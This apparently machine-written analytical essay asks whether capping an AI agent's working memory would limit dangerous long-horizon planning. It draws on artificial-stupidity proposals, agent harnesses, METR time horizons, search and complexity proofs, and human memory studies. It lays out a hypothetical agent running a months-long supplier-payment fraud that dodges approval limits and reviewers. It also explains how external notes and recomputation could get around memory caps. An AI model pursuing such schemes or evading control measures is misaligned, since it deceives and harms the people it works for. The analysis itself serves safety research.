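# Does limiting working memory limit an AI system's capacity for dangerous long-horizon planning?

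## Proposals to cap an AI system's memory

A memory cap is a deliberate limit on how much information an AI system can hold or carry forward, meant to make the system safer. The idea comes from human working memory, which holds only the handful of items a person is using at the moment and is one of the tighter limits on human thought. An AI system has no such natural limit, but its designers could choose to give it very little memory. If long, harmful plans require a large working memory, a system with a small one should be bad at making them and carrying them out.

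### The artificial stupidity proposal

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposes numerical limits on an AI system's memory, and a shorter version, *Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2020), gives the same limits. "Artificial stupidity" is their term for limits that designers deliberately introduce so that a machine does no better than a person at some task. Before anyone proposed such limits for safety, programmers gave chatbots typing errors to help them pass as human, and video-game designers made computer-controlled enemies miss their first shot. Trazzi and Yampolskiy wanted to limit artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the general intellectual ability of a person, in the same way. They point out that Go programs went from strong amateur to superhuman in a few months, so a system that reaches human level may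 not stay there unless designers limit it.

For working memory, Trazzi and Yampolskiy start from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people hold "7 ± 2" items at once (later estimates are lower). These items are chunks, groups of things that a person has learned through long practice to treat as one. They then picture the machine's memory as two tapes, following a model of human computation by the computer scientist Manuel Blum. The long tape holds what the system has stored. The short tape would contain "at most two or three 64-bit pointers", each the address of a chunk on the long tape. The system would store new items slowly but look them up quickly with the right pointer, though designers would have to keep lookup slower than human recall. The papers give no reason for the drop from seven items to two or three.

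Trazzi and Yampolskiy also propose a limit on long-term storage. They take 10⁷ bits as a workable size, following Alan Turing's 1950 guess that this might be enough for a machine to pass his imitation game, and they call anything above 10 Gb unsafe. The compressed text of English Wikipedia takes up about 12 Gb, so they reason that a system with storage on that scale could keep an encyclopedia permanently available and would be "qualitatively superintelligent" in that sense. This argument is much weaker now that anyone with a phone, and any chatbot with a search tool, has the same access. The limit would also exclude nearly all of today's leading language models on size alone. A model stores what it has learned in numerical weights, and at 16 bits per weight even 10 gigabytes has room for only 5 billion of them, a small fraction of what the largest models use.

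The storage limit restricts what a system knows. Only the pointer limit concerns working memory, and it is less restrictive than it appears. A 24-bit address can identify any single bit in a store of 10⁷ bits, so a 64-bit pointer can reach everything on the long tape. The design specifies little about how much data a pointer may lead to, which could be one word or a complete plan.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy do not present the hardware limits as sufficient, and assume that software limits will also prevent the system from upgrading its own hardware or "just buying computing power online". Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they distinguish a mind that is merely faster than a human one from a mind that is better in kind, and they accept that a machine on human-sized hardware could still be better in kind. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* suggests either hard-coding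 a rule against the system rewriting its own code or encrypting that code. According to the paper, a system of at most human intelligence would not be persuasive enough to get people to change the code for it. That is hard to accept, since human swindlers often persuade people to reveal their passwords.

The 2018 paper's safeguard against harmful planning is a human bias rather than a memory limit. Among the biases it lists that designers might copy into an AGI is the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take. Trazzi and Yampolskiy write that this bias "would prohibit the AGI from successfully planning a takeover", but people with the planning fallacy regularly finish long projects, though late. Neither paper reports an experiment on memory and planning. The 2018 paper ends by acknowledging that blocking self-improvement may prove very difficult, that a system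 under such heavy constraints may not be generally intelligent, and that the whole design assumes the first AGI will be a neural network built in imitation of the brain.

*Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020), a review of approaches to AI safety, treats artificial stupidity as a separate paradigm and calls it "substrate-dependent" because it tunes the machine's hardware to match the human original. Most AI systems that now act with some independence are language-model agents. They have no clear counterpart to Trazzi and Yampolskiy's short tape, so what a cap would apply to depends on how the agent works.

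### How a language-model agent works

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. The network runs once to produce each token, in a step called a forward pass. The text so far enters as lists of numbers, one for each token. A fixed stack of layers transforms these lists, with each position using information from the positions before it, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The intermediate numbers, called activations, are not added to the text. Software usually caches some of them to avoid repeating work, but they depend only on the weights and the text, so the model can recompute them from the same text.

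A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time. Apart from what training has stored in the weights, all information from earlier steps reaches the model through this window. This is why it helps for a model to write out its reasoning before it answers or acts, which is called a chain of thought. A single forward pass allows only as many successive operations as the model has layers, but by writing down intermediate results and reading them back, the model can continue reasoning for thousands of passes.

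On its own, a model only produces text. It becomes an agent when the software around it, called the harness, acts on that text. The harness gives the model a task, and the model writes a request to run a program, search the web or edit a file. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the context window and runs the model again. This loop can repeat hundreds or thousands of times. When the window fills up, many harnesses use compaction, in which the model summarizes its history and continues from the summary in a fresh context. A harness may also provide files where the model can keep notes.

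### Which part is the working memory?

Three parts of an agent have some claim to be its working memory, and a cap would mean something different for each.

The activations inside a forward pass function much like human working memory, since they are what the system is computing with at a given instant. Their form is very different, with thousands of numbers per token in every layer, and researchers have no settled way to count how many "items" these represent. A person can also keep thinking about the same few items for as long as a problem takes, whereas a forward pass stops after its last layer.

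The context window is the obvious target for a cap because it has a definite size that a developer can lower. The agent loses any material that falls outside it unless something has saved that material. But several commercial models accept a million tokens, roughly 750,000 English words, and text in the window does not fade within seconds as an unrehearsed phone number does. The nearest human equivalent is a pile of open books on a desk. Trazzi and Yampolskiy's short tape would hold three 64-bit pointers, or 192 bits. Specifying a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits, so the tape would have room for about eleven tokens.

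A third kind of memory is whatever an agent carries from one session to the next, such as summaries, notes and saved files. In a person this would count as long-term memory, or as a diary. The computer scientist Chad DeChant argues that this kind of lasting memory brings risks of its own. It may matter more than the other two for a plan that runs for months, because good notes let an agent with a tiny context window pick up where it left off, while an agent that carries nothing over starts each session with no record of its earlier work, even if its window holds a million tokens.

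### Dangerous long-horizon planning

A long-horizon task takes many steps, and later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Planning for such a task means choosing actions now for what they make possible much later. Most such planning is harmless, and customers pay for much of it. It becomes dangerous when the goal is harmful and the plan's length helps make the harm possible, either because the harm needs long preparation or because each step looks innocent by itself.

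Suppose a company lets an agent handle its payments to suppliers, and the agent sets out to steal. In January it registers a fake cleaning firm as a supplier and pays it a small, plausible invoice. It keeps the invoices small for three months to build a payment history. In May it raises the amounts to just below the level that requires a manager's approval. In June an accountant asks to see the contract, and the agent must produce one that fits everything it wrote in January. A reviewer looking at any single week would find routine bookkeeping.

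The agent has to make this plan, which involves comparing courses of action and seeing that small invoices in February prepare the way for large ones in May. It has to carry the plan out, which involves keeping track of what it has done and what it has told each person, and repairing the scheme when the accountant interferes. It also has to keep its goal, so that in June it still intends to steal after hundreds of sessions of honest work and many summaries of it. An agent can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, an agent that could never devise the fraud might carry out one that a criminal had written for it, and an agent that devised an excellent fraud might lose the plan the next time its context is compacted. A memory cap that weakened one of these abilities could therefore leave the others as they were.

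### How long a task agents can now complete

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals to attempt most of the tasks, runs each agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the time a person needs. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

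In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, which is more than three working days for a skilled person. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling about every 3.6 months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that she had guessed in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative.

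The exact number of hours is less certain than the trend. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) notes that human times in the new set of tasks are mostly estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked METR's analysis to include the uncertainty in human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant. However, a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

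METR's typical long task is like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A thousand one-hour maths problems in a row do not count as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each take one. An agent that succeeds at a long task must somehow carry information from earlier steps to later ones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the time horizon, attributes its growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use. It does not list larger memory, although adapting to a mistake presumably requires some record of it.

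A horizon of 27 hours does not show that an agent could carry out the payments fraud. The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not elapsed time, and agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. The fraud might take only a few dozen hours of work, but that work is spread over six months, with long gaps and with people who react. METR's main tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria. Models do worse on work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, and found the extrapolated horizons 33 and 41 times too long at an 80 percent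 success rate. Keeping an accountant satisfied for six months probably has more in common with such work than with debugging.

### The question in testable form

An experimenter could test the case for a memory cap by reducing an agent's memory and measuring how far its time horizon falls. The cap would be a serious restraint if the horizon fell from 27 hours to a few minutes, but close to useless if it fell only to 25 hours.

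The comparison is reliable only to the extent that the experimenter controls everything else, and the harness is the factor most likely to distort it. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the same OpenAI model got two different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. It scored 62.7 percent with a neutral harness and 99.9 percent, the figure announced in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, with OpenAI's own harness. An experimenter who shrank the context window but also improved the agent's note-taking might therefore find no loss in performance, while one who removed the notes along with the window would not know which had mattered.

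Changes in time horizon also need careful interpretation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the systems hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. A fall from five hours to 30 minutes is therefore a much greater loss of ability than a fall from 30 minutes to three, although both are tenfold drops. A single horizon also would not separate planning from execution or show whether the agent had kept to its goal, so each of these needs its own measurement. In each case, the question is how much planning ability an agent loses when its memory shrinks but the model, tools, tasks and time allowed stay the same.

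## How much memory a long plan needs

A planner uses memory to compare possible courses of action, to hold the plan it chooses and to keep track of what has happened. None of these tasks needs memory that grows in proportion to the plan's length. Computer scientists have worked out fairly precisely how much memory they take, and in many cases a planner with very little memory can still find and carry out a very long plan if it has enough time.

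### Searching for a plan

Planning amounts to searching a tree. The root is the present situation, each branch is an action the planner could take, and each branch ends at the situation that would result. If the planner has b choices at every step and the goal is d steps away, there are bᵈ sequences of actions to consider. With 10 choices per step and a goal 20 steps away, there are 10²⁰ sequences.

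The order in which the planner explores the tree determines how much it must store. Breadth-first search examines all the situations one step away, then all those two steps away, and so on. It generates each level from the one above, so it must keep a whole level in memory, and in the example it ends up storing about 10²⁰ situations. At one byte each, they would fill 100 million one-terabyte drives. Depth-first search follows one line of action to a set depth, then backs up to the last point with an untried option and continues from there. It stores only the current line and the alternatives along it, about b × d situations, or 200 in the example. Another version regenerates the alternatives when it needs them and stores only the 20 situations on the current line.

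A language model could search the same way in a scratchpad, which is text it writes for its own later use. If it described each situation in 50 tokens, 200 situations would take 10,000 tokens and 20 would take 1,000, as long as the harness deleted the lines the model had given up on.

Depth-first search needs a depth limit, and the right one is rarely clear in advance. If the limit is too low, the search misses the goal. If it is too high, the search wastes time and may produce a needlessly long plan. Korf (1985), in *Depth-First Iterative-Deepening*, analysed a remedy that chess programs already used. The planner searches to depth one, discards everything, restarts with a limit of two, and keeps raising the limit until it reaches the goal. The repetition adds little work because most of the tree lies in its deepest level. With b choices per step, the planner generates at most (1 − 1/b)⁻²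 times as many situations as that level contains, or about 1.23 times as many when b is ten.

Korf proved that no planner searching a tree blindly can beat this method by more than a constant factor in time or memory. Some memory is unavoidable, because a computation that runs for t steps without repeating itself passes through t different internal states. Telling those states apart takes log₂ t bits, which is 67 bits for 10²⁰ steps.

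Korf also tried the method on the Fifteen Puzzle, a 4-by-4 tray of numbered tiles that the player slides into order. He compared two programs that used the same estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. A*, the standard program, stores the positions it generates and always extends the most promising one. IDA* runs a series of depth-first searches, which it cuts short using the estimate, and stores only the sequence of moves it is currently exploring. IDA* solved all 100 random starting positions. It took a median of 30 minutes of computer time, and its solutions averaged 53 moves. A* solved none of them because it ran out of memory after storing about 30,000 positions.

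The method works less well when many routes lead to the same situation, because a planner with no record of where it has been will explore the same situations repeatedly. Suppose a programmer has to make ten independent edits to a file. The edits can be made in 3.6 million different orders, but at any point the file is in one of only 1,024 states, depending on which edits are done. A depth-first search might try every order, while a breadth-first search that records past situations would visit each state once.

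Storing little also doesn't shrink the search tree. At a billion situations per second, searching 10²⁰ of them would take about 3,000 years. Planners that succeed at this depth use knowledge to skip most of the tree, and storing that knowledge also takes memory.

### Trading memory for time

*Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases* (Korf, 1997) measured how much stored knowledge can shorten a search. Rubik's Cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions. Korf's program calculated in advance how many moves it takes to solve parts of the cube, such as the eight corner pieces, and stored the answers in tables called pattern databases. Solving the whole cube takes at least as many moves as solving its corners, so the program could drop any sequence of moves that led to a position whose table entry exceeded the number of moves left. A search to a depth of 18 moves would have taken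 over 250 years on Korf's workstation with a simpler estimate that needed almost no memory, but it took less than four weeks with 82 megabytes of tables.

A larger table shortens the search because it accounts for more of the solution's moves. If a puzzle has n positions and b choices per step, a typical solution takes about log n moves, with the logarithm to base b. By the same reasoning, a table with m entries accounts for about log m of those moves. The search has to cover the remaining log n − log m moves, so it examines about n/m positions. For the cube, this formula predicts about 250 billion positions, and the actual average over ten random cubes was 353 billion. *A Space-Time Tradeoff for Memory-Based Heuristics* reports a large-scale experiment that confirmed a direct relationship between table size and search time.

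Under this formula, a memory cap that cut a planner's tables to a tenth of their size would make the planner ten times slower, and its operator could restore the speed with ten times the computing power. The memory's speed also matters. Korf's program examined 700,000 positions per second with its tables in main memory, but he calculated that a disk of the time would have allowed only about 100 lookups per second.

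Holte (2014), in *Korf's Conjecture and the Future of Abstraction-based Heuristics*, pointed out that the formula is discouraging for large problems, because the number of positions grows exponentially with the size of a puzzle, and if memory stays fixed, search time must too. But Holte also collected cases in which planners do much better than the formula predicts. In one, compressing a table to a ninth of its size made the search only 2.25 times longer. In another, the task was to sort a stack of pancakes by flipping the top part of the stack. Doubling the stack from 20 to 40 pancakes multiplies the number of possible arrangements by about 3 × 10²⁹, yet the search examined only 120 times as many positions. These puzzles have a regular structure, which lets the planner use one small table for several parts of the problem.

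### Plans with and without a rule

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle shows how much structure can reduce the memory a plan needs. The player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves. At one token per move, the written plan would not fit in a million-token context window.

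A player does not need to write the plan out. Each disk is on one of three pegs, and the disks on a peg are always ordered by size, so there are 3²⁰ possible positions, about 3.5 billion. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion values, enough to record any position. The rule for the next move is short. On odd-numbered moves, the player moves the smallest disk one peg along a fixed cycle, from the starting peg to the spare peg to the target peg and back to the start. On even-numbered moves, the player makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. One more bit records whether the next move is odd or even, for a total of 33 bits. Trazzi and Yampolskiy's short tape holds 192 bits, several times what is needed. Language-model agents that each handled a single move have completed a plan of this length.

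Now suppose that a safe opens only after 1,048,575 turns of a dial, each left or right, and that the manufacturer chose each turn by tossing a coin. This plan is as long as the other one, but it follows no rule, so a burglar must store every turn, at one bit each. A context window of 8,000 tokens, with a vocabulary of 2¹⁷ possible tokens, holds 8,000 × 17 = 136,000 bits, about an eighth of the sequence. Nearly all the possible sequences would be too long to fit under any encoding, because there are far more of them than the window's 2¹³⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible contents.

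The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it. For the Hanoi plan it is a few lines of code, and for the safe it is about the length of the plan itself. Most real plans lie somewhere between. In the payments fraud described earlier, the strategy fits in a sentence: keep the invoices small for three months, then raise them to just below the approval limit. The details, such as the name of the fake firm and the wording of its letters, follow no rule, so the agent needs a record of them. But if it sends one invoice a week for six months and uses 50 tokens to record each, the record comes to 1,300 tokens, less than a sixth of an 8,000-token window.

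### What computer scientists have proved

There are also general proofs about planning with little memory, which cover problems less orderly than Hanoi. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) analyses a standard model that describes the world as a list of true-or-false conditions. Each action requires certain conditions to hold and makes certain conditions true or false. With 100 conditions there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible situations, and the shortest plan can have nearly that many steps. Even so, a program can determine with little memory whether a plan exists.

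A program can search for a long plan with little memory by repeatedly halving the problem. To check whether a plan of at most N steps leads from the start to the goal, it picks a possible midpoint, then checks whether N/2 steps lead from the start to the midpoint and another N/2 lead from there to the goal. It checks each half the same way, down to single steps, and tries another midpoint if one fails. Because it finishes the first half before starting the second, it can use the same memory for both, and it never stores more than about log₂ N situations. If 100 true-or-false conditions describe each situation, searching for a plan of up to 2¹⁰⁰ steps means storing about 100 situations of 100 bits each, or about 10,000 bits. An agent could even carry out the plan without storing it, by recomputing before each step which action brings the goal closer.

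Bylander also proved that this kind of planning is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class. The proof uses the Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows a fixed table of rules and reads and writes symbols on a tape. Bylander turned each rule into an action, so that finding a plan is equivalent to running the machine.

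*Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) proves a theorem that applies to long computations of every kind. If a Turing machine with several tapes solves a problem in t steps, another machine can solve it with memory proportional to √(t log t). The best previous bound, from 1975, was proportional to t/log t. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, the bound falls from about 25 billion tape cells to about 6 million.

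Williams's proof divides the computation into blocks of steps. The outcome of each block depends on the block just before it and the few earlier blocks that last wrote on the stretches of tape it uses, so the final block is the root of a tree of earlier ones. Williams worked through this tree with an algorithm by Cook and Mertz, which needs very little memory but computes the same blocks many times. The obvious method would save no memory. The theorem puts no limit on how long the computation takes with so little memory. Williams also did not know how to extend the theorem to all machines that, like ordinary computers, can jump straight to any memory address.

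Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, connected memory of this sort to the context window of transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. They proved that WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)]. SPACE[s(n)] is the set of yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can solve with about s(n) cells of tape when the input has length n. WINDOW[s(n)] is the set that a transformer of fixed size can solve with a context window of about s(n) tokens and a chain of thought of any length. The equality holds whenever s(n) is at least n, so the window must have room for the whole input.

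The straightforward half of the proof shows that a Turing machine can imitate the transformer by keeping the latest s(n) tokens on its tape and calculating the next one. To show that the transformer can also imitate a Turing machine, Li and Wang treat the window as a queue, which drops its oldest token and adds a new one at each step. Each token carries a symbol from the machine's tape and the machine's current state. The transformer reads the oldest symbol and the latest state, applies the machine's rule and writes the result as the next token, so the tape's contents keep circulating through the window. Earlier proofs required a window that grew with the running time, but in this one the window only has to be large enough to hold the tape's current contents.

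Li and Wang's window still grows with the input, but a deployed model's window has a fixed maximum size. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, asked what a fixed model can compute when some of the text does not fit in its window. They assumed fixed numerical precision and a harness that performs only simple operations, such as moving tokens in and out of the window. Under these assumptions, what the system can compute depends heavily on how the harness handles the text that does not fit.

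If the harness only summarizes, the system can compute no more than a machine with a fixed amount of memory. The harness fills the context window with input, replaces the contents with a summary, and reads in the next stretch. A Turing machine can simulate this with enough tape to hold one window and calculate one token, and the amount of tape needed does not grow with the input. Such a system cannot check, for strings of every length, whether the second half repeats the first.

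The system becomes more powerful if the harness appends the model's output to the end of the full text and moves the window forward by one token. The text then passes through the window repeatedly, and the model can revise it on each pass. Each step removes one token and adds one, so the text never grows, and a Turing machine can imitate the system with memory proportional to the input. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) shows that a window of two tokens is enough to imitate any machine with that much memory, and Cui and colleagues use this result to prove the converse. If the model may sometimes add two tokens in a step, the text can grow, and the system gains the full power of a Turing machine.

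A model that can read and write an external memory can also compute anything a Turing machine can. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed this with Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, without changing its weights. A simple harness fetched a prompt from an external store, gave it to the model, and saved the values that the model's answer assigned. The prompts encoded the rules of a universal Turing machine, which can imitate any other, with 15 states and two symbols. The model had only 29 different cases to handle and got all of them right, so by induction the system would run correctly for any number of steps. Shortening an agent's context window would therefore not reduce what it could compute in principle, as long as it could still read and write a file and the window had room for the prompts.

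### When memory is the real limit

A Tower of Hanoi player who looks at the disks before every move needs no memory between moves, because each position on the shortest route determines the next move. More generally, an agent loses nothing by forgetting how it reached its present situation if it can observe everything relevant about that situation and the results of an action depend only on the situation and the action.

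An agent needs memory when it sees only part of its situation, a condition called partial observability. For example, a robot might pass a sign saying "left" or "right" at the entrance to a corridor and have to choose which way to turn at the far end. If it cannot go back to the sign, it has to remember one bit of information, or it can only guess and will be wrong half the time. It needs the same one bit whether the corridor is ten steps long or ten million.

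The memory requirement can be stated exactly for a finite-state controller, which is an agent with a fixed number of internal states. Its current state determines its next action, and that state and the latest observation determine its next state. If two histories leave the controller in the same state, it will respond the same way to the same later observations. It therefore needs at least as many states as there are histories that each require different later behaviour.

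Suppose such an agent sees a random 40-digit code once and has to enter it the following week. There are 10⁴⁰ possible codes, so it needs about 133 bits of memory. If its only memory were two 64-bit pointers, it could distinguish 2¹²⁸ codes and would enter the right one at most 3.4 percent of the time, however intelligent it was and however much computing power or time it had.

The weakness that Cui and colleagues found in summaries has the same cause. In their model, the harness reads the input once, so the system cannot return to the first half of the string after summarizing it. A machine that could reread the input would need to store little more than which two positions it was comparing.

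Whether a memory cap prevents a plan depends less on the plan's length than on how many facts the agent must retain because it cannot look them up again. When the accountant in the fraud example asks for a contract in June, the agent has to match what it said in January. If its old emails are still in the company's mail system, it can search for them. But if it gave the details over the phone and nobody recorded the call, it must keep them in its own memory. It must also remember something about the scheme itself, or it would have no reason to search for the emails. All of this might take only a few hundred tokens, so a cap of 8,000 would not prevent the fraud.

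### From proofs to working agents

These results show what is possible in principle and do not account for computation time. In Li and Wang's construction, a Turing machine that runs for t steps on s cells of tape becomes a chain of thought of about t × s tokens. For a million steps and a window of 8,000 tokens, that is 8 billion tokens, which would take two and a half years to write at 100 tokens per second. Li and Wang leave open whether the factor of s is necessary. Bylander's halving method is far slower. It may have to try 2¹⁰⁰ midpoints at each of its 100 levels, so an agent that must act before the end of the quarter could not use it.

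A theorem about very large problems may also be irrelevant to problems of ordinary size. In October 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that every method for solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. According to *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026), Anthropic's algorithm is faster than brute force only for problems with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables.

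The proofs also assume that the model never makes a mistake. An agent that follows the Hanoi rule with one error in every million moves has a 35 percent chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error. With one error in every 100,000 moves, the chance drops to about 1 in 36,000. More memory would help only if the agent used it to check its work. In his 2023 experiment, Schuurmans described the model's behaviour as "brittle". He could not get it to handle if-then-else instructions reliably, and he failed with some of the other models he tried. Schuurmans and colleagues later wrote a single prompt with which Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a similar system. Both experiments tested individual steps, so neither measured how well a model keeps to a long plan in a changing environment.

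The proofs also do not show that training will produce a model that uses its memory well. Li and Wang chose their transformer's weights by hand and designed its single layer to carry out one machine's rules. Cui and colleagues caution that a proof of computability does not establish whether a model can learn a solution, apply it to new cases or use it robustly. A real agent may therefore lose a lot of ability when its window shrinks, even though a perfect program would lose none.

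Cui and colleagues' proof that summaries give only constant memory offers weaker support for a cap than it seems to, because it concerns inputs that grow without limit and the constant can be very large. An 8,000-token window has enough bits to record a position in a Hanoi puzzle with about 85,000 disks. Solving that puzzle takes far more moves than anyone could carry out, so a summarizing agent with this window would run out of time long before its memory limited the length of its plan.

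## Working memory, chunking and expertise in people

People plan with a very small working memory. Psychologists have measured its capacity and studied how planning suffers when another task occupies part of it, and how experts learn to handle far more material than it could hold directly. Trazzi and Yampolskiy took their limit of a few pointers from accounts of human thinking, so the human evidence is a good way to check whether a small working memory keeps plans short.

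### Measuring the limit

The usual test measures memory span, the longest list a person can usually repeat correctly after an experimenter reads it out at about one item per second. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, discussed spans that his colleague Hayes had measured for several kinds of material. People could repeat about nine binary digits (zeros and ones) and about five words picked at random from a list of 1,000.

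These results show that working memory is not limited to a fixed number of bits. A binary digit carries one bit, a decimal digit about 3.3 bits, and a word from a list of 1,000 about ten bits. The number of items people recalled fell only from nine binary digits to five words, while the information in them rose from nine bits to about 50. If working memory were limited to 23 bits, roughly the information in a typical span of seven decimal digits, people would recall 23 binary digits but only two or three words.

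Miller concluded that memory span is limited by the number of chunks. Five short English words contain about 15 speech sounds, but a listener who knows the language remembers them as five items. He compared this to learning Morse code, where a beginner first hears each dot and dash separately, then letters, and eventually words and phrases. The operator can still hold about the same number of chunks, but each one contains more of the message.

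Miller also described an experiment by Sidney Smith, who taught people to regroup binary digits. The sequence 101000100111001110 has 18 digits, twice the normal span. Split into threes, it becomes 101 000 100 111 001 110, and if each group has a one-digit name from 0 to 7, the person only has to remember 504716. Smith gave 20 people five or ten minutes to study such schemes. Their spans improved, but by less than the regrouping should have allowed, apparently because they lost part of the next group while translating the last one. Smith then drilled himself until the translation was nearly automatic, and could recall about 40 binary digits.

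Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that Miller's figure of seven was too high. He put the real capacity at three to five chunks and said Miller had meant seven partly as a rhetorical device. People can exceed the limit in an ordinary span test by silently repeating the list or grouping items as they hear them. Cowan suggested that only the focus of attention has a fixed capacity, while other temporary stores lose their contents over time.

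*Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes later experiments in which Chen and Cowan tested this by teaching people pairs of words until each pair worked as a unit. When participants had to keep speaking during the test, which prevents silent rehearsal, they recalled about three chunks, whether the chunks were single words or pairs. When they could rehearse and were scored strictly on the order of the words, they did equally well on eight single words and on four pairs, which suggests a limit of eight words. Rehearsing a pair takes as long as rehearsing two words, so chunking helps less when a task depends on rehearsal.

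### Slots or a shared resource

Psychologists disagree about whether working memory has a fixed number of places. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes the two main positions. According to the slots account, a person stores about four items precisely and has to guess about any others. According to the resource account, a person can store any number of items, but the items share one limited resource, so each additional item makes the others less precise.

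Suppose someone looks briefly at eight coloured squares and then has to match the colour of one of them. The slots account predicts that the answer will be either close to the right colour or a pure guess. The resource account predicts that it will usually be roughly right, with larger errors than with only two squares. The two accounts are hard to tell apart because a very imprecise memory produces answers that look like guesses. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, many current theories treat working memory as the part of long-term memory that attention keeps active, which makes attention the scarce resource.

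The difference between the slots and resource accounts affects how a system with a memory cap would fail. On the resource account, an overloaded person still remembers everything, but less precisely. A digital pointer cannot lose precision like this, because an address with one wrong bit leads to a different record. Trazzi and Yampolskiy's short tape is therefore a slots design, whichever account is right about people.

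### Planning with a full head

Chess is useful for studying how the limit affects planning because the choices are clear and ratings measure skill. *Chess as a Behavioral Model* (2013) puts the average number of legal moves in a position at about 37. Two moves by each side therefore give nearly 1.9 million possible sequences (37⁴), and no player examines more than a tiny fraction of them.

In *Working memory in chess*, Robbins, Anderson and colleagues (1996) had players do a second task while remembering or analysing positions. They used a model that divides working memory into a loop for inner speech, a sketchpad for visual and spatial material, and a central executive that directs attention. Repeating a word occupies the loop, pressing keys in a fixed pattern occupies the sketchpad, and calling out letters in random order occupies the executive, because the speaker must keep avoiding patterns.

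In the first experiment, 20 players looked at a position with 16 pieces for ten seconds and then rebuilt it. Dixon's *Key study*, a summary for psychology students, gives average scores of around 16 out of 25 for players who kept repeating "the" and around 4 for players who kept pressing keys. Producing random letters lowered scores about as much as pressing keys, while repeating the word made no difference.

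The second experiment tested planning. *Working Memory in Chess*, a teaching summary by Hartland, reports that 12 members of the Cambridge University chess club had three minutes to find a sequence of moves that would force checkmate or win material. Again, repeating "see-saw" did no harm but pressing keys did. Generating random letters was much more disruptive than in the first experiment, so choosing a move seems to depend on the executive more than remembering a position does.

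Robbins and colleagues found no difference between weak and strong players in how much the second tasks hurt their play. (Hartland's summary says strong players were less distracted, which contradicts the paper's abstract.) The experiments had so few players that they could easily have missed a modest difference, but they give no sign that expertise lets a player plan without working memory. Strong players apparently depend on the same limited working memory as weak players but use it more effectively.

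Reasoning tasks outside chess give similar results. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* reviews experiments in which people drew conclusions from short statements about shapes while doing a second task. Producing random numbers accounted for 35 percent of the variance in their accuracy, compared with 8 percent for repeated counting and 9 percent for tapping keys in a fixed order. In both sets of experiments, the second task that hurt performance most takes up attention as well as storage. A cap that reduced an AI system's storage without distracting it might therefore impair it less than producing random letters impairs a chess player.

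### How people cut a decision tree down

Because working memory holds so little, people planning ahead skip most of the possible sequences of actions. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) studied which ones they skip. Their 46 volunteers used two keys to move between six boxes on a screen. Each box led to two others, and every move won or lost points. The volunteers had to plan two to eight moves to earn as many points as possible, and eight moves allow 2⁸ = 256 sequences.

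The largest gain was always 140 points, but the largest loss was 140, 100 or 70, depending on the group. People in all three groups tended to stop considering a sequence as soon as it reached a large loss. This did not hurt the 140 group's scores, because an equally good route always avoided the loss. In the other two groups, the best route sometimes went through the loss to a larger gain, but people still tended to stop at the loss and so missed it. A model that assumed full look-ahead matched 77 percent of choices, while one that included this habit and an attraction to boxes that had previously given high rewards matched 91 percent.

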